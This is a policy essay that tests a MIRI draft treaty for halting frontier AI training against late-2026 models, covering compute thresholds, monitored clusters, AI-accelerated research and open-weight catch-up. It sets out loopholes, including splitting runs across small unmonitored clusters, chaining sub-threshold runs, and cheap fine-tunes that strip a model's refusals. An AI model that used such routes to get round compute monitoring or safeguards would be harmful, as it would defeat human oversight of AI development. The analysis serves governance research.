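The most detailed proposal for released weights comes from Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to halt the development of superintelligence. Their November 2025 draft describes an agreement led by the United States and China. In the commentary on Article IV, they concede that it is not feasible to prevent people from using published weights, but they think it is feasible to prevent large modifications.

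Article IV bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Article II counts any training of a model that existed before the agreement as post-training, so a company that resumed DeepSeek-V3's pretraining would be subject to the lower limit.

A run between 10^22 FLOP and the relevant ceiling would need approval in advance. The operator would have to disclose its code and data, use only approved techniques, and get written permission from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Runs below 10^22 FLOP would need no permission.

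This puts the duty on whoever modifies a model and does not restrict ordinary use. It is stricter than a default-halt rule because even a good safety case would not allow a modifier to exceed the ceiling. The coalition's technical body could make exceptions for activities it considers safe, such as medical technology.

### Why the draft uses these numbers

Scher and colleagues chose 10^24 because it was slightly below the compute used for models near the frontier in August 2025. DeepSeek-V3, for example, used about 3 × 10^24. They expected models below the ceiling to be safe with the methods of the time, and wanted some margin in case methods improved. They chose 10^22 because hobbyists were unlikely to reach it by accident and models of that size had seemed harmless.

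The draft's commentary explains the purpose of the 10^23 ceiling but does not derive the number, and it describes the draft's numbers generally as best guesses. A separate ceiling for further training makes sense because between 50 and 100 models had already passed 10^24 by mid-2025. If further training counted toward that total, even a tiny adjustment to one of them would be illegal.

The ceiling of 10^23 FLOP is 2% of the compute used to train gpt-oss-120b. It would allow ordinary customisation but not work on the scale of Cursor's Composer 2, for which Cursor's own training used about three times as much compute as the base model's. If the base model took at least 10^24 FLOP, Cursor's training used at least 30 times the ceiling.

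The draft would enforce these limits by requiring larger groups of AI chips to be kept in declared, monitored facilities. The requirement covers any group with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or more memory than those 16 chips combined (1,280 gigabytes). Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

### What 10^23 FLOP means in chips and days

Scher and colleagues assume that training uses 8-bit arithmetic and achieves half of a chip's peak speed. An H100's peak is about 1.98 × 10^15 operations per second, so at half that speed, 16 of them would perform about 1.58 × 10^16 operations per second. They would take 6.3 million seconds, or 73 days, to perform 10^23 operations.

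The table extends the calculation to Nvidia's newer B200, assuming a peak of 4.5 × 10^15 operations per second and the same 50% efficiency.

| Chips | 10^22 FLOP | 10^23 FLOP | 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 H100s | 1.2 days | 12 days | 117 days |
| 7 B200s | 7.3 days | 73 days | 2 years |
| 100 B200s | 12 hours | 5 days | 51 days |
| 1,000 B200s | 1.2 hours | 12 hours | 5 days |

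With 16-bit arithmetic, these times would roughly double. Reinforcement learning could take even longer, because the model spends much of the run generating answers, which chips often do at well below half their peak speed.

The draft measures the size of an unmonitored cluster in H100-equivalents, so newer chips would let developers build one with fewer chips but would not make it much faster. Seven B200s have about the same computing capacity as 16 H100s, while a standard server with eight B200s would exceed the limit.

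By this calculation, a 16-chip cluster could reach the post-training ceiling of 10^23 operations in about ten weeks and then keep going, with nobody monitoring it. Reaching the ceiling would cost about $70,000, assuming a rental price of $2.50 per chip-hour. This is a weakness in the draft, because its commentary justifies the 16-chip limit partly on the grounds that such a cluster would take an impractical two years to reach 10^24.

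Lowering the post-training ceiling would not fix this, because a smaller run is easier to hide. Lowering the cluster limit to eight H100s, which Scher and colleagues mention as a possible revision, would double the time, to 146 days. It would also bring many more laboratories and small companies under monitoring.

People might also combine several small clusters. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) calls this draft's cluster limit the most restrictive compute proposal in the literature, but notes that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are easier to spread across machines than pretraining. Five clusters could in theory reach 10^23 FLOP in 15 days. The draft bans linking small clusters to evade monitoring and restricts research that would make this easier, so enforcement would rely on inspectors and informants to find violations.

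### Changes too small to need permission

Much smaller runs can still make a model more dangerous. O'Brien and colleagues attacked their filtered models with 300 million tokens of scientific text. Suppose someone used that much text on a larger model that applies 30 billion parameters to each token. At six operations per parameter per token, the run would take:

6 × (3 × 10^10) × (3 × 10^8) = 5.4 × 10^19 FLOP

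That is less than 1% of the amount that requires approval, and 16 H100s could do it in about an hour at the draft's assumed speed. The full 10^23 would be enough to train on about 560 billion tokens, slightly more than O'Brien and colleagues used to build each of their models from scratch. The ceiling could therefore stop a company from turning an old model into a new frontier model, but it could not stop an attacker from removing the old model's refusals.

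The draft also applies its ceiling to each run without specifying whether successive runs count toward it together. Twenty groups could each train the same weights in turn with 9 × 10^21 FLOP, adding 1.8 × 10^23 FLOP in total, without any of them needing permission. A cumulative limit would be hard to enforce on open weights because they don't come with a reliable record of who has trained them.

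Better scaffolding wouldn't count toward the ceiling. The draft's research restrictions might slow the invention of new methods, but people could keep using existing ones.

### Testing the draft against the models of late 2026

Barnett, who worked on the draft, says it permits the use of existing models because they are not catastrophically dangerous. He defines catastrophic danger broadly, to include models that could substantially help to build a more dangerous system and models that someone could modify to cause harm. The draft's assumption that existing models fall outside this definition was easier to accept in August 2025 than it is now.

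When Z.AI released GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it cited the risk of misuse and first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings. It then widened access, and published the weights only after completing its safety evaluations. The company evidently did not take the model's safety for granted, though this doesn't establish that GLM-5.3 is dangerous.

The draft would leave people free to use GLM-5.3 and any stronger model that a developer publishes before the agreement takes effect. Setting an earlier cut-off date would not remove the copies people already have.

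If one of these models turned out to be catastrophically dangerous, governments would have to monitor use as well as training. Barnett thinks monitoring use could become effectively impossible for a released model that runs on a small cluster. The draft's own numbers support that concern, since an unmonitored cluster may have 1,280 gigabytes of memory, which is enough to hold and run a 1-terabyte model. The memory limit is more useful against retraining, because adjusting all of a model's weights takes several times as much memory as running it. However, methods that train only a small set of added weights need much less.

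Better training methods have also weakened the 10^24 ceiling. Barnett cites estimates that the compute needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. Over the 16 months from August 2025 to December 2026, it would fall by a factor of about 4 at the slow rate and over 200 at the fast one. Even at the slow rate, 10^24 FLOP would now produce roughly the capability that required 4 × 10^24 in August 2025, which is about the amount used to train DeepSeek-R1. That would eliminate the margin Scher and colleagues left below the frontier models of 2025. These estimates may not apply equally to post-training, but the 10^23 ceiling probably allows more improvement than it did when they proposed it.

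The draft partly addresses this by letting the head of its technical body change the thresholds immediately for 30 days, after which the United States and China would have to approve the change. But a lower threshold affects only future training. Article XIII lets the body test models that come from declared training, but does not expressly cover an old model that nobody has retrained. This gap is easy to fix for open weights, because the body could download and test them without anyone's permission. It should test them before the agreement takes effect, while governments can still decide whether it is acceptable to leave their use unrestricted.

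The burden on lawful users would be moderate for most and heavy for some. People could keep running and lightly adjusting the models they have. But a hospital with more than 16 H100-equivalents on its premises would have to declare them and accept monitoring, or move them to a larger facility and work remotely, which it may have chosen open weights to avoid. A company planning an adjustment of more than 10^22 FLOP would also have to show its training data to inspectors from two governments.

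### Defences against misuse

In Tse and colleagues' framework, a developer suspends the release of any model it places in the "red zone" of unacceptable risk. If a model moves into that zone after publication, the response has to shift from the model to the people and organisations around it. This includes making misuse less harmful, for example by fixing vulnerable software or requiring companies that make DNA to check orders for dangerous sequences.

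These measures apply to copies that no inspector can find, and they also work against people who use a different model. Software maintainers, DNA companies and taxpayers pay most of the cost, while lawful users of the model pay very little.

Open weights can help defenders too. A security team can adapt a model and run it on its own network during an attack, without sending confidential data to an outside company. A ban on possessing the weights would prevent this.

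Defenders do better if they start before a dangerous ability is widely available. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave dozens of organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and Cisco, early access to Claude Mythos so that they could find and fix vulnerabilities. ARI reports that experts warned competitors and open-weight models would soon catch up. A regulator could arrange similar work with a closed model before accepting a safety case for publishing the weights of a comparably capable model.

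Attackers can still look for systems that nobody has repaired or suppliers that don't check orders. Scher and colleagues doubt that defence is enough, and give biological weapons as a possible case where attacking will continue to take fewer resources than defending. Even if software eventually becomes very secure, they expect a period in which AI can attack systems that defenders haven't yet fixed. A halt on stronger models would give defenders more time, but they would need to use it to fix the weaknesses that released models can already exploit.

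## Whether the gaps defeat the halt

Under a default-halt rule, AI companies' staff could probably keep using existing models, strangers could keep running downloaded weights, and developers in other countries could keep training new ones. Some critics conclude that a halt would cost a great deal and achieve little. Their argument has three premises:

1. During the halt, capability can still grow or spread through channels that the rule doesn't cover.
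2. Those channels are large enough to replace most of what the rule stops.
3. Developers and attackers will move to them.

If all three are true, the halt fails, though it may fail at one aim and succeed at another. It could be meant to prevent systems more capable than today's, to limit misuse of existing models, or to give safety researchers time to learn how to control stronger systems. A criminal who runs gpt-oss-120b on a rented server in 2028 undermines the effort to limit misuse, but doesn't bring a stronger system any closer. A company that spends the halt designing its next model does bring one closer, without adding to the misuse of existing models.

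### Growth and spread

The first premise is true, but it combines growth in capability with its spread. Capability grows when a model can do something no earlier model could, and it spreads when more people get access to an ability that some model already had. People who copy released weights or strip their safeguards mostly spread capability. Post-training, better scaffolding and new foreign models can make it grow.

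The spread of open-weight models mainly affects misuse. A halt can't do much about the copies on private drives, but those copies don't show that it can't prevent stronger models from being developed. A halt is mostly a rule about development, so even one with no gaps would do little about present misuse if it left existing models in service. Limiting misuse takes safeguards, withdrawals and better defences, with or without a halt.

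Growth is more damaging because it could produce the systems the halt was supposed to prevent. How much growth would continue depends partly on what AI companies do with their existing models.

### Existing models used to design new ones

Staff at AI companies already use models to write code, run experiments and analyse results. During a halt on training, they could ask an existing model to plan the next training run, write the software for it, prepare problems for reinforcement learning and test ideas on models too small for the rule to cover. The company would carry out no covered run, but it would have a better design ready when the halt ended.

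In the extreme case, called recursive self-improvement, a model builds a better successor without human help, and the successor does the same. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports Amodei as saying that current models can't do this but might be able to in the near future. A weaker version, in which models help human researchers work faster, seems to be happening already, though people disagree about how much faster.

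The most detailed evidence comes from METR's investigation of Anthropic between August and October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR saw data on training, computing power and unreleased models, and interviewed staff. Since October 2025, the company's scores on its own index of benchmarks had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused this. It estimated that about 80% of the current speed-up came from the use of AI, but stressed that this estimate was very uncertain.

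If the contributions simply add up, those figures imply a large effect. The pace rose by 0.9, from 1 to 1.9, and AI assistance accounts for 80% of that, or about 0.7. Without it, Anthropic would be progressing at about 1.2 times its old pace, more than a third slower than it is now.

There are several reasons to doubt an effect of that size. METR would not have been surprised by an overall speed-up as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, and AI may improve faster at these than at other work. Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most useful. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give other developers a roadmap, in a reply reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*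 (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

Staff estimates of their own productivity are weaker evidence. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the most capable internal model thought it made them about 12 times as productive. METR gave these answers very little weight because they came from quick Slack polls and because one person's gain does not speed up the whole company by the same factor. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an Anthropic risk report for relying on a small staff survey and, in its view, overlooking the possibility that AI would substantially speed up research before automating all of it.

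Records of completed work are somewhat better evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled each researcher's output. He based this on Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024, and he assumed that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion.

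By contrast, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, finds that the best score by a public model on its capabilities index has risen in a straight line since September 2024, by 14 points a year. If AI assistance were increasingly speeding up the whole field, the line should have started to curve upward. Another Epoch AI analysis found an acceleration on three of four measures, but it seems to have come from the arrival of reasoning models, which could have been developed without AI doing any of the research. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged in spring 2026 that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to speed up progress greatly. Fist, Khan and colleagues, in *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, find evidence for rapid progress towards automated AI research but consider its effect on capability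 less clear.

The public and private evidence may be compatible, because the best public models could improve steadily for a while even if progress inside one company had sped up. Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, concedes that the public models alone could be read as steady progress with one jump, but says the acceleration becomes clear when Anthropic's unreleased models are included. According to The Indian Express, three of those models finished training between July and October.

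A real speed-up seems likely, though a factor of 1.3 is much easier to defend than a factor of 2. All of this evidence comes from a company that was free to train large models. During a halt, researchers couldn't test their ideas at full size, and some ideas that work on small models fail on large ones. AI assistance would therefore probably speed up progress less during a halt than it does now, unless the rule leaves a lot of room for experiments.

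### The waiting period

Anthropic's 14-day wait, which Amodei announced on 30 November, is meant to limit this kind of acceleration. The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that after Anthropic finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will wait 14 days before using that model in research to develop future models.

Once Anthropic considers a model safe for internal use, staff can use it for safety tests and alignment research during the two-week wait, according to Revista EyN's *Anthropic pone un límite al uso de IA*. The wait is voluntary and experimental. Amodei's proposed law would require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which an authority could extend, with narrow exceptions for safety work.

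A wait limits how often the cycle of self-improvement can repeat. If a model can't help build its successor for 14 days, there can be at most 26 generations a year, even if training takes no time. A 60-day wait lowers the maximum to six, and a 90-day wait lowers it to four. Anthropic has recently finished a model every month or two, so a 14-day wait would hardly slow it now. Its researchers would use the previous model for another two weeks. The wait would matter much more if automated research shortened the cycle to a few days.

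A waiting period is much less useful during a halt because existing models get older and no new ones replace them. A model finished the day before the cut-off date would become available for capability research within 90 days and remain available until the halt ended.

Longer age limits have the same problem. A reader's comment on the AI Futures Project blog quotes an option from the proposal by Lifland and colleagues, under which only AIs trained at least nine months earlier could do or assist AI research. In a two-year halt, every existing model would pass that test after nine months. The reader also points out that deciding when training ends would be difficult. A developer could choose an early date and keep adjusting the model.

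A halt therefore needs to restrict what staff use models for. They could use existing models for safety research, security and ordinary office work, but not to design or prepare a covered successor. Lifland and colleagues also describe a blunter option, a temporary pause on improving frontier capabilities that includes internal models. One way to enforce it would be to make companies use all their compute for inference (running finished models). Researchers and their AI assistants would then have no chips for experiments.

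The exemption for safety work would be the difficult part to police, because a model that speeds up the training software for an honesty experiment has also sped up the software for the next frontier run. A rule could require safety teams to use separate accounts and computers, keep logs, and hold back any code that would help with capability training until the halt ends. This would be much easier to enforce than a limit on downloaded weights, because only a few companies have frontier models and they run them on their own or rented machines. Amodei wants evaluators with employee-like access inside the companies, and they could check the logs.

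### How much delay is left

The second premise is about size, and a simple calculation shows how large the gaps would have to be. Suppose a halt lasts T years, and a share r of normal progress continues through the gaps. Capability then advances by rT years' worth of progress instead of T, so the halt delays it by:

T − rT = T(1 − r)

If 30% of normal progress continues during a two-year halt (r = 0.3), the halt delays capability by 1.4 years. Nobody has measured r, so the numbers are only illustrative, but the gaps have to be very large before the delay disappears. If half of normal progress continues, the delay is still one year, and if 80% continues, it is about five months.

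The formula leaves out the rebound after the halt. Companies would have stored designs and more chips, and could progress faster than normal for a while. If this let them recover half a year, the 1.4 years would shrink to 0.9. Reviewing the first new runs one at a time could limit the rebound, and a default-halt rule would do this anyway.

The same formula gives a rough estimate of how much internal use of AI would shorten the delay. Suppose r would be 0.15 without AI, and existing models double researchers' pace, raising r to 0.3. The delay then falls from 1.7 years to 1.4, or by three to four months.

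However, safety researchers can use the same models. If AI doubles their pace too, they can do 2.8 years' worth of unaided work in the 1.4 years. If the rule bans the use of AI in both kinds of research, they have 1.7 years and do 1.7 years' worth. If the rule allows AI for safety research only, and companies obey, safety researchers do 3.4 years' worth in the same 1.7 years.

| Use of existing models | Delay from a two-year halt | Safety work done in that time, in years of unaided work |
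|---|---|---|
| Allowed for all research | 1.4 years | 2.8 |
| Banned from all research | 1.7 years | 1.7 |
| Allowed for safety research only | 1.7 years | 3.4 |

So on these assumptions, a total ban would be the worst option for buying time. Allowing everything would beat banning everything as long as AI sped up safety work by more than about 21%. AI may not speed it up that much, since METR's estimate covers well-specified tasks, and finding out whether a model is hiding something is not one. Still, 21% is a low threshold, which is a good reason to keep the exemption for safety work even if companies would abuse it a little.

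### When open developers would catch up

The formula works for developers the rule covers. Developers in other countries might not slow down at all, and many of them publish their weights. How soon they would reach a frozen frontier depends on how far behind they are when the halt begins.

Estimates of that lag vary. Freedom Bunker (2026), a partisan site that opposes Amodei's plan, quotes his view that American frontier developers are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. It also reports that Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, about two months after OpenAI released Astra. A single index can make a model look closer to the frontier than it is, and American companies have stronger models that they haven't released.

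The table below uses lags of four, seven and 12 months. Twelve months is the top of Amodei's range, and the other two lags are assumptions. Another assumption is that the covered companies stop completely for two years.

| Lag at the start | Time to reach the frozen frontier at normal pace | Time at half pace | Delay to the world's best model after two years, at normal pace | Delay at half pace |
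|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 4 months | 8 months | 4 months | 16 months |
| 7 months | 7 months | 14 months | 7 months | 19 months |
| 12 months | 12 months | 24 months | 12 months | 24 months |

If an open developer starts four months behind and keeps its normal pace, it ends a two-year halt 20 months beyond the frozen frontier. Without the halt, the American companies would have been 24 months beyond it, so the halt delays the world's most capable model by only four months. A ten-year halt would also delay it by only four months, because once the open developer has caught up with the frozen frontier, the delay equals its original lag. This is the most serious version of the critics' argument against the halt as a way to prevent stronger systems.

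How long open developers would take to catch up depends on how independent they are. Some train their models partly on the outputs of closed models. If half of a developer's pace comes from this copying and the halt ends it, the developer's pace halves and its catch-up time doubles, as in the table. More generally, if a share c of its pace comes from copying, a lag of L months takes L/(1 − c) months to close.

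The halt might not end the copying at once, though. Developers can still train weaker models on the outputs of closed models that stay in service, so copying could continue until the open developers had nearly caught up and had no better model to copy. Suppose a developer four months behind keeps its normal pace until it reaches the frontier, then moves at half that pace. Two years into the halt, it would be ten months beyond the frontier, so the halt would have gained 14 months. Copying would slow earlier if companies withdrew their best models or got better at detecting customers who collect outputs for training.

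Besides copying, open developers depend on published research, leaked methods and the knowledge that something is possible. *America First*, from the newsletter mtslive, cites a rough estimate by the researcher Gavin Leech of the sources of foreign developers' progress. It argues that pacing American capabilities would very plausibly slow open models elsewhere too, but says it is unclear how confident Leech is in his numbers.

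Open models that catch up would affect the aim of limiting misuse before they affect the other aims. Once an open model matches the frozen frontier, anyone can keep a copy of abilities that were previously available only through a company's filters. Under the table's assumptions, defenders would have between four months and two years before then to fix software and check suppliers.

### Whether anyone would move

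Developers in other countries and attackers who use open weights already use channels that the rule leaves open, so they would not have to move. The third premise is therefore about the companies that the rule covers. These companies would have researchers with little to do, expensive chips and investors who expect growth, which would give them strong reasons to look for permitted ways to improve their products. They would probably put more work into scaffolding and upgrades, much as owners of old American power plants kept them running longer when new ones became more expensive.

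Anthropic's recent delay is weak evidence in the other direction. The Straits Times reports that postponing pretraining helped the company move staff to security and monitoring, where they found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. But Anthropic chose the delay and could expect to train again in January. A company facing a compulsory two-year halt would have more time to find the gaps and more to gain from using them.

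Companies could also use their chips to sell more access to existing models, perhaps at lower prices, and earn money without improving anything. The third premise therefore seems true of some covered companies and some of their work, but they wouldn't necessarily redirect all of their research through the gaps. How much they redirected would depend on the penalties and on whether anyone was checking.

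### The dispute over partial coverage

Many objections to rules on American companies are about China. Freedom Bunker complains that Amodei's law would bind only American laboratories while Chinese ones publish new flagship weights nearly every month. According to InfoCom, President Trump has cited the risk of China catching up to argue for lighter rules. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) argues more narrowly that domestic rules penalising open-weight systems would favour closed ones at home and give other countries the lead in open models.

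The best reply to the China objection is that American policy affects how quickly foreign developers can follow. Amodei wants to block shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, end remote access from China to data centres, protect weights and confidential methods, and act against copying. If these measures halved the pace of open developers, a two-year halt would gain at least 16 months on the table's assumptions, instead of as little as four. If they barely worked, the critics would be right about a long halt by one country, and only an international agreement could fix the problem. This reply doesn't answer Brookings' point, because slowing foreign developers doesn't help American users who want weights they can keep.

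Supporters of a full ban think pacing is too weak. Common Dreams reports that Sanders compared AI development to racing towards a cliff, where easing off the accelerator is not enough. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, thinks Amodei's waiting periods would still let the industry get "dangerously close to the line". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project argue that judging models case by case won't work, because nobody knows how to reliably determine a model's future dangers. Companies could therefore continue dangerous work with official approval.

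Yoon's objection is persuasive against a 14-day wait, and probably against a 90-day one. Westover and Sheffield's objection is harder to apply to a default-halt rule. Such a rule keeps a model off when nobody can tell whether it is safe, so their worry is justified only if reviewers accept weak cases. A ban would remove reviewers' discretion, but an American ban on new systems would not bind foreign developers either, and a ban on possession would not recover the copies on private drives. Those gaps are therefore not a reason to prefer a ban to a halt.

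The AI Futures Project also holds that a temporary slowdown is worthwhile. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group accepts that people can't prevent superintelligence but thinks they can delay it until 2040, so that the world is ready for it. The delay formula supports this view for a wide range of r. The strongest objection is that a delay is valuable only if people use it well. If companies spend two years storing up designs while safety researchers lack access to the strongest models, the world could end up no better prepared.

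Companies may also help create the gaps. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, quoted by Common Dreams, agrees with many of Amodei's proposals but says the only federal bill Anthropic has backed would have restricted the government's power to block dangerous models except when they pose imminent catastrophic harm. If that account is right, a legislator should judge Anthropic's support for pacing by the bill text it endorses.

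### Which gaps to close first

The table ranks six gaps by the damage they do to each aim and by how hard they are to close. A rank of 1 marks the most damaging gap or the hardest to close. The ranks are judgements that assume a US-led halt of about two years.

| Gap | Preventing stronger systems | Limiting present misuse | Buying time for safety work | Difficulty of closing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
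| Upgrades that escape review | 1 | 4 | 1 | 5 |
| Uncovered developers training new models | 2 | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| Existing models used for AI research | 3 | 6 | 4 | 4 |
| Better scaffolding and more computation per answer | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| New open-weight releases without review | 5 | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Open weights already released | 6 | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Upgrades are the first gap to close for two of the aims, because they would let the leading companies keep improving from the first day of the halt, while foreign developers would need months to catch up. If Zvi is right that post-training produced most of OpenAI's gains up to late 2025, leaving post-training outside the rule could push r well above 0.5. A cumulative limit on upgrades and a re-test would close much of this gap, and the regulator would have to apply them to only a few companies.

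Developers the rule doesn't cover would become the largest problem in a longer halt, because the time they need to catch up eventually limits the delay. An American regulator can't close this gap without help from other governments or export controls that work unusually well.

Internal research ranks lower among the gaps if the halt is meant to buy time than if it is meant to prevent stronger systems, because it also speeds up safety work. Limiting the purposes for which models can be used internally, with logs that evaluators can inspect, should catch large programmes to design successors. It won't catch a researcher who asks a chatbot for one idea, but that hardly matters. Scaffolding is harder to control because outsiders can build it without telling the developer, although re-tests would catch some of the gains in served models.

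The gap for new open-weight releases is the easiest to close, because a known company must make a decision before it publishes the weights. Closing it is also urgent, because each careless release widens the gap for weights already published. An early cut-off date would reduce the rush to finish or publish models before the rule applies.

Downloaded weights undermine the aim of limiting misuse more than any other gap, and a halt can do the least about them, even if it restricts altering them. Time spent redrafting the halt to cover every private copy would be better spent on defences against misuse.
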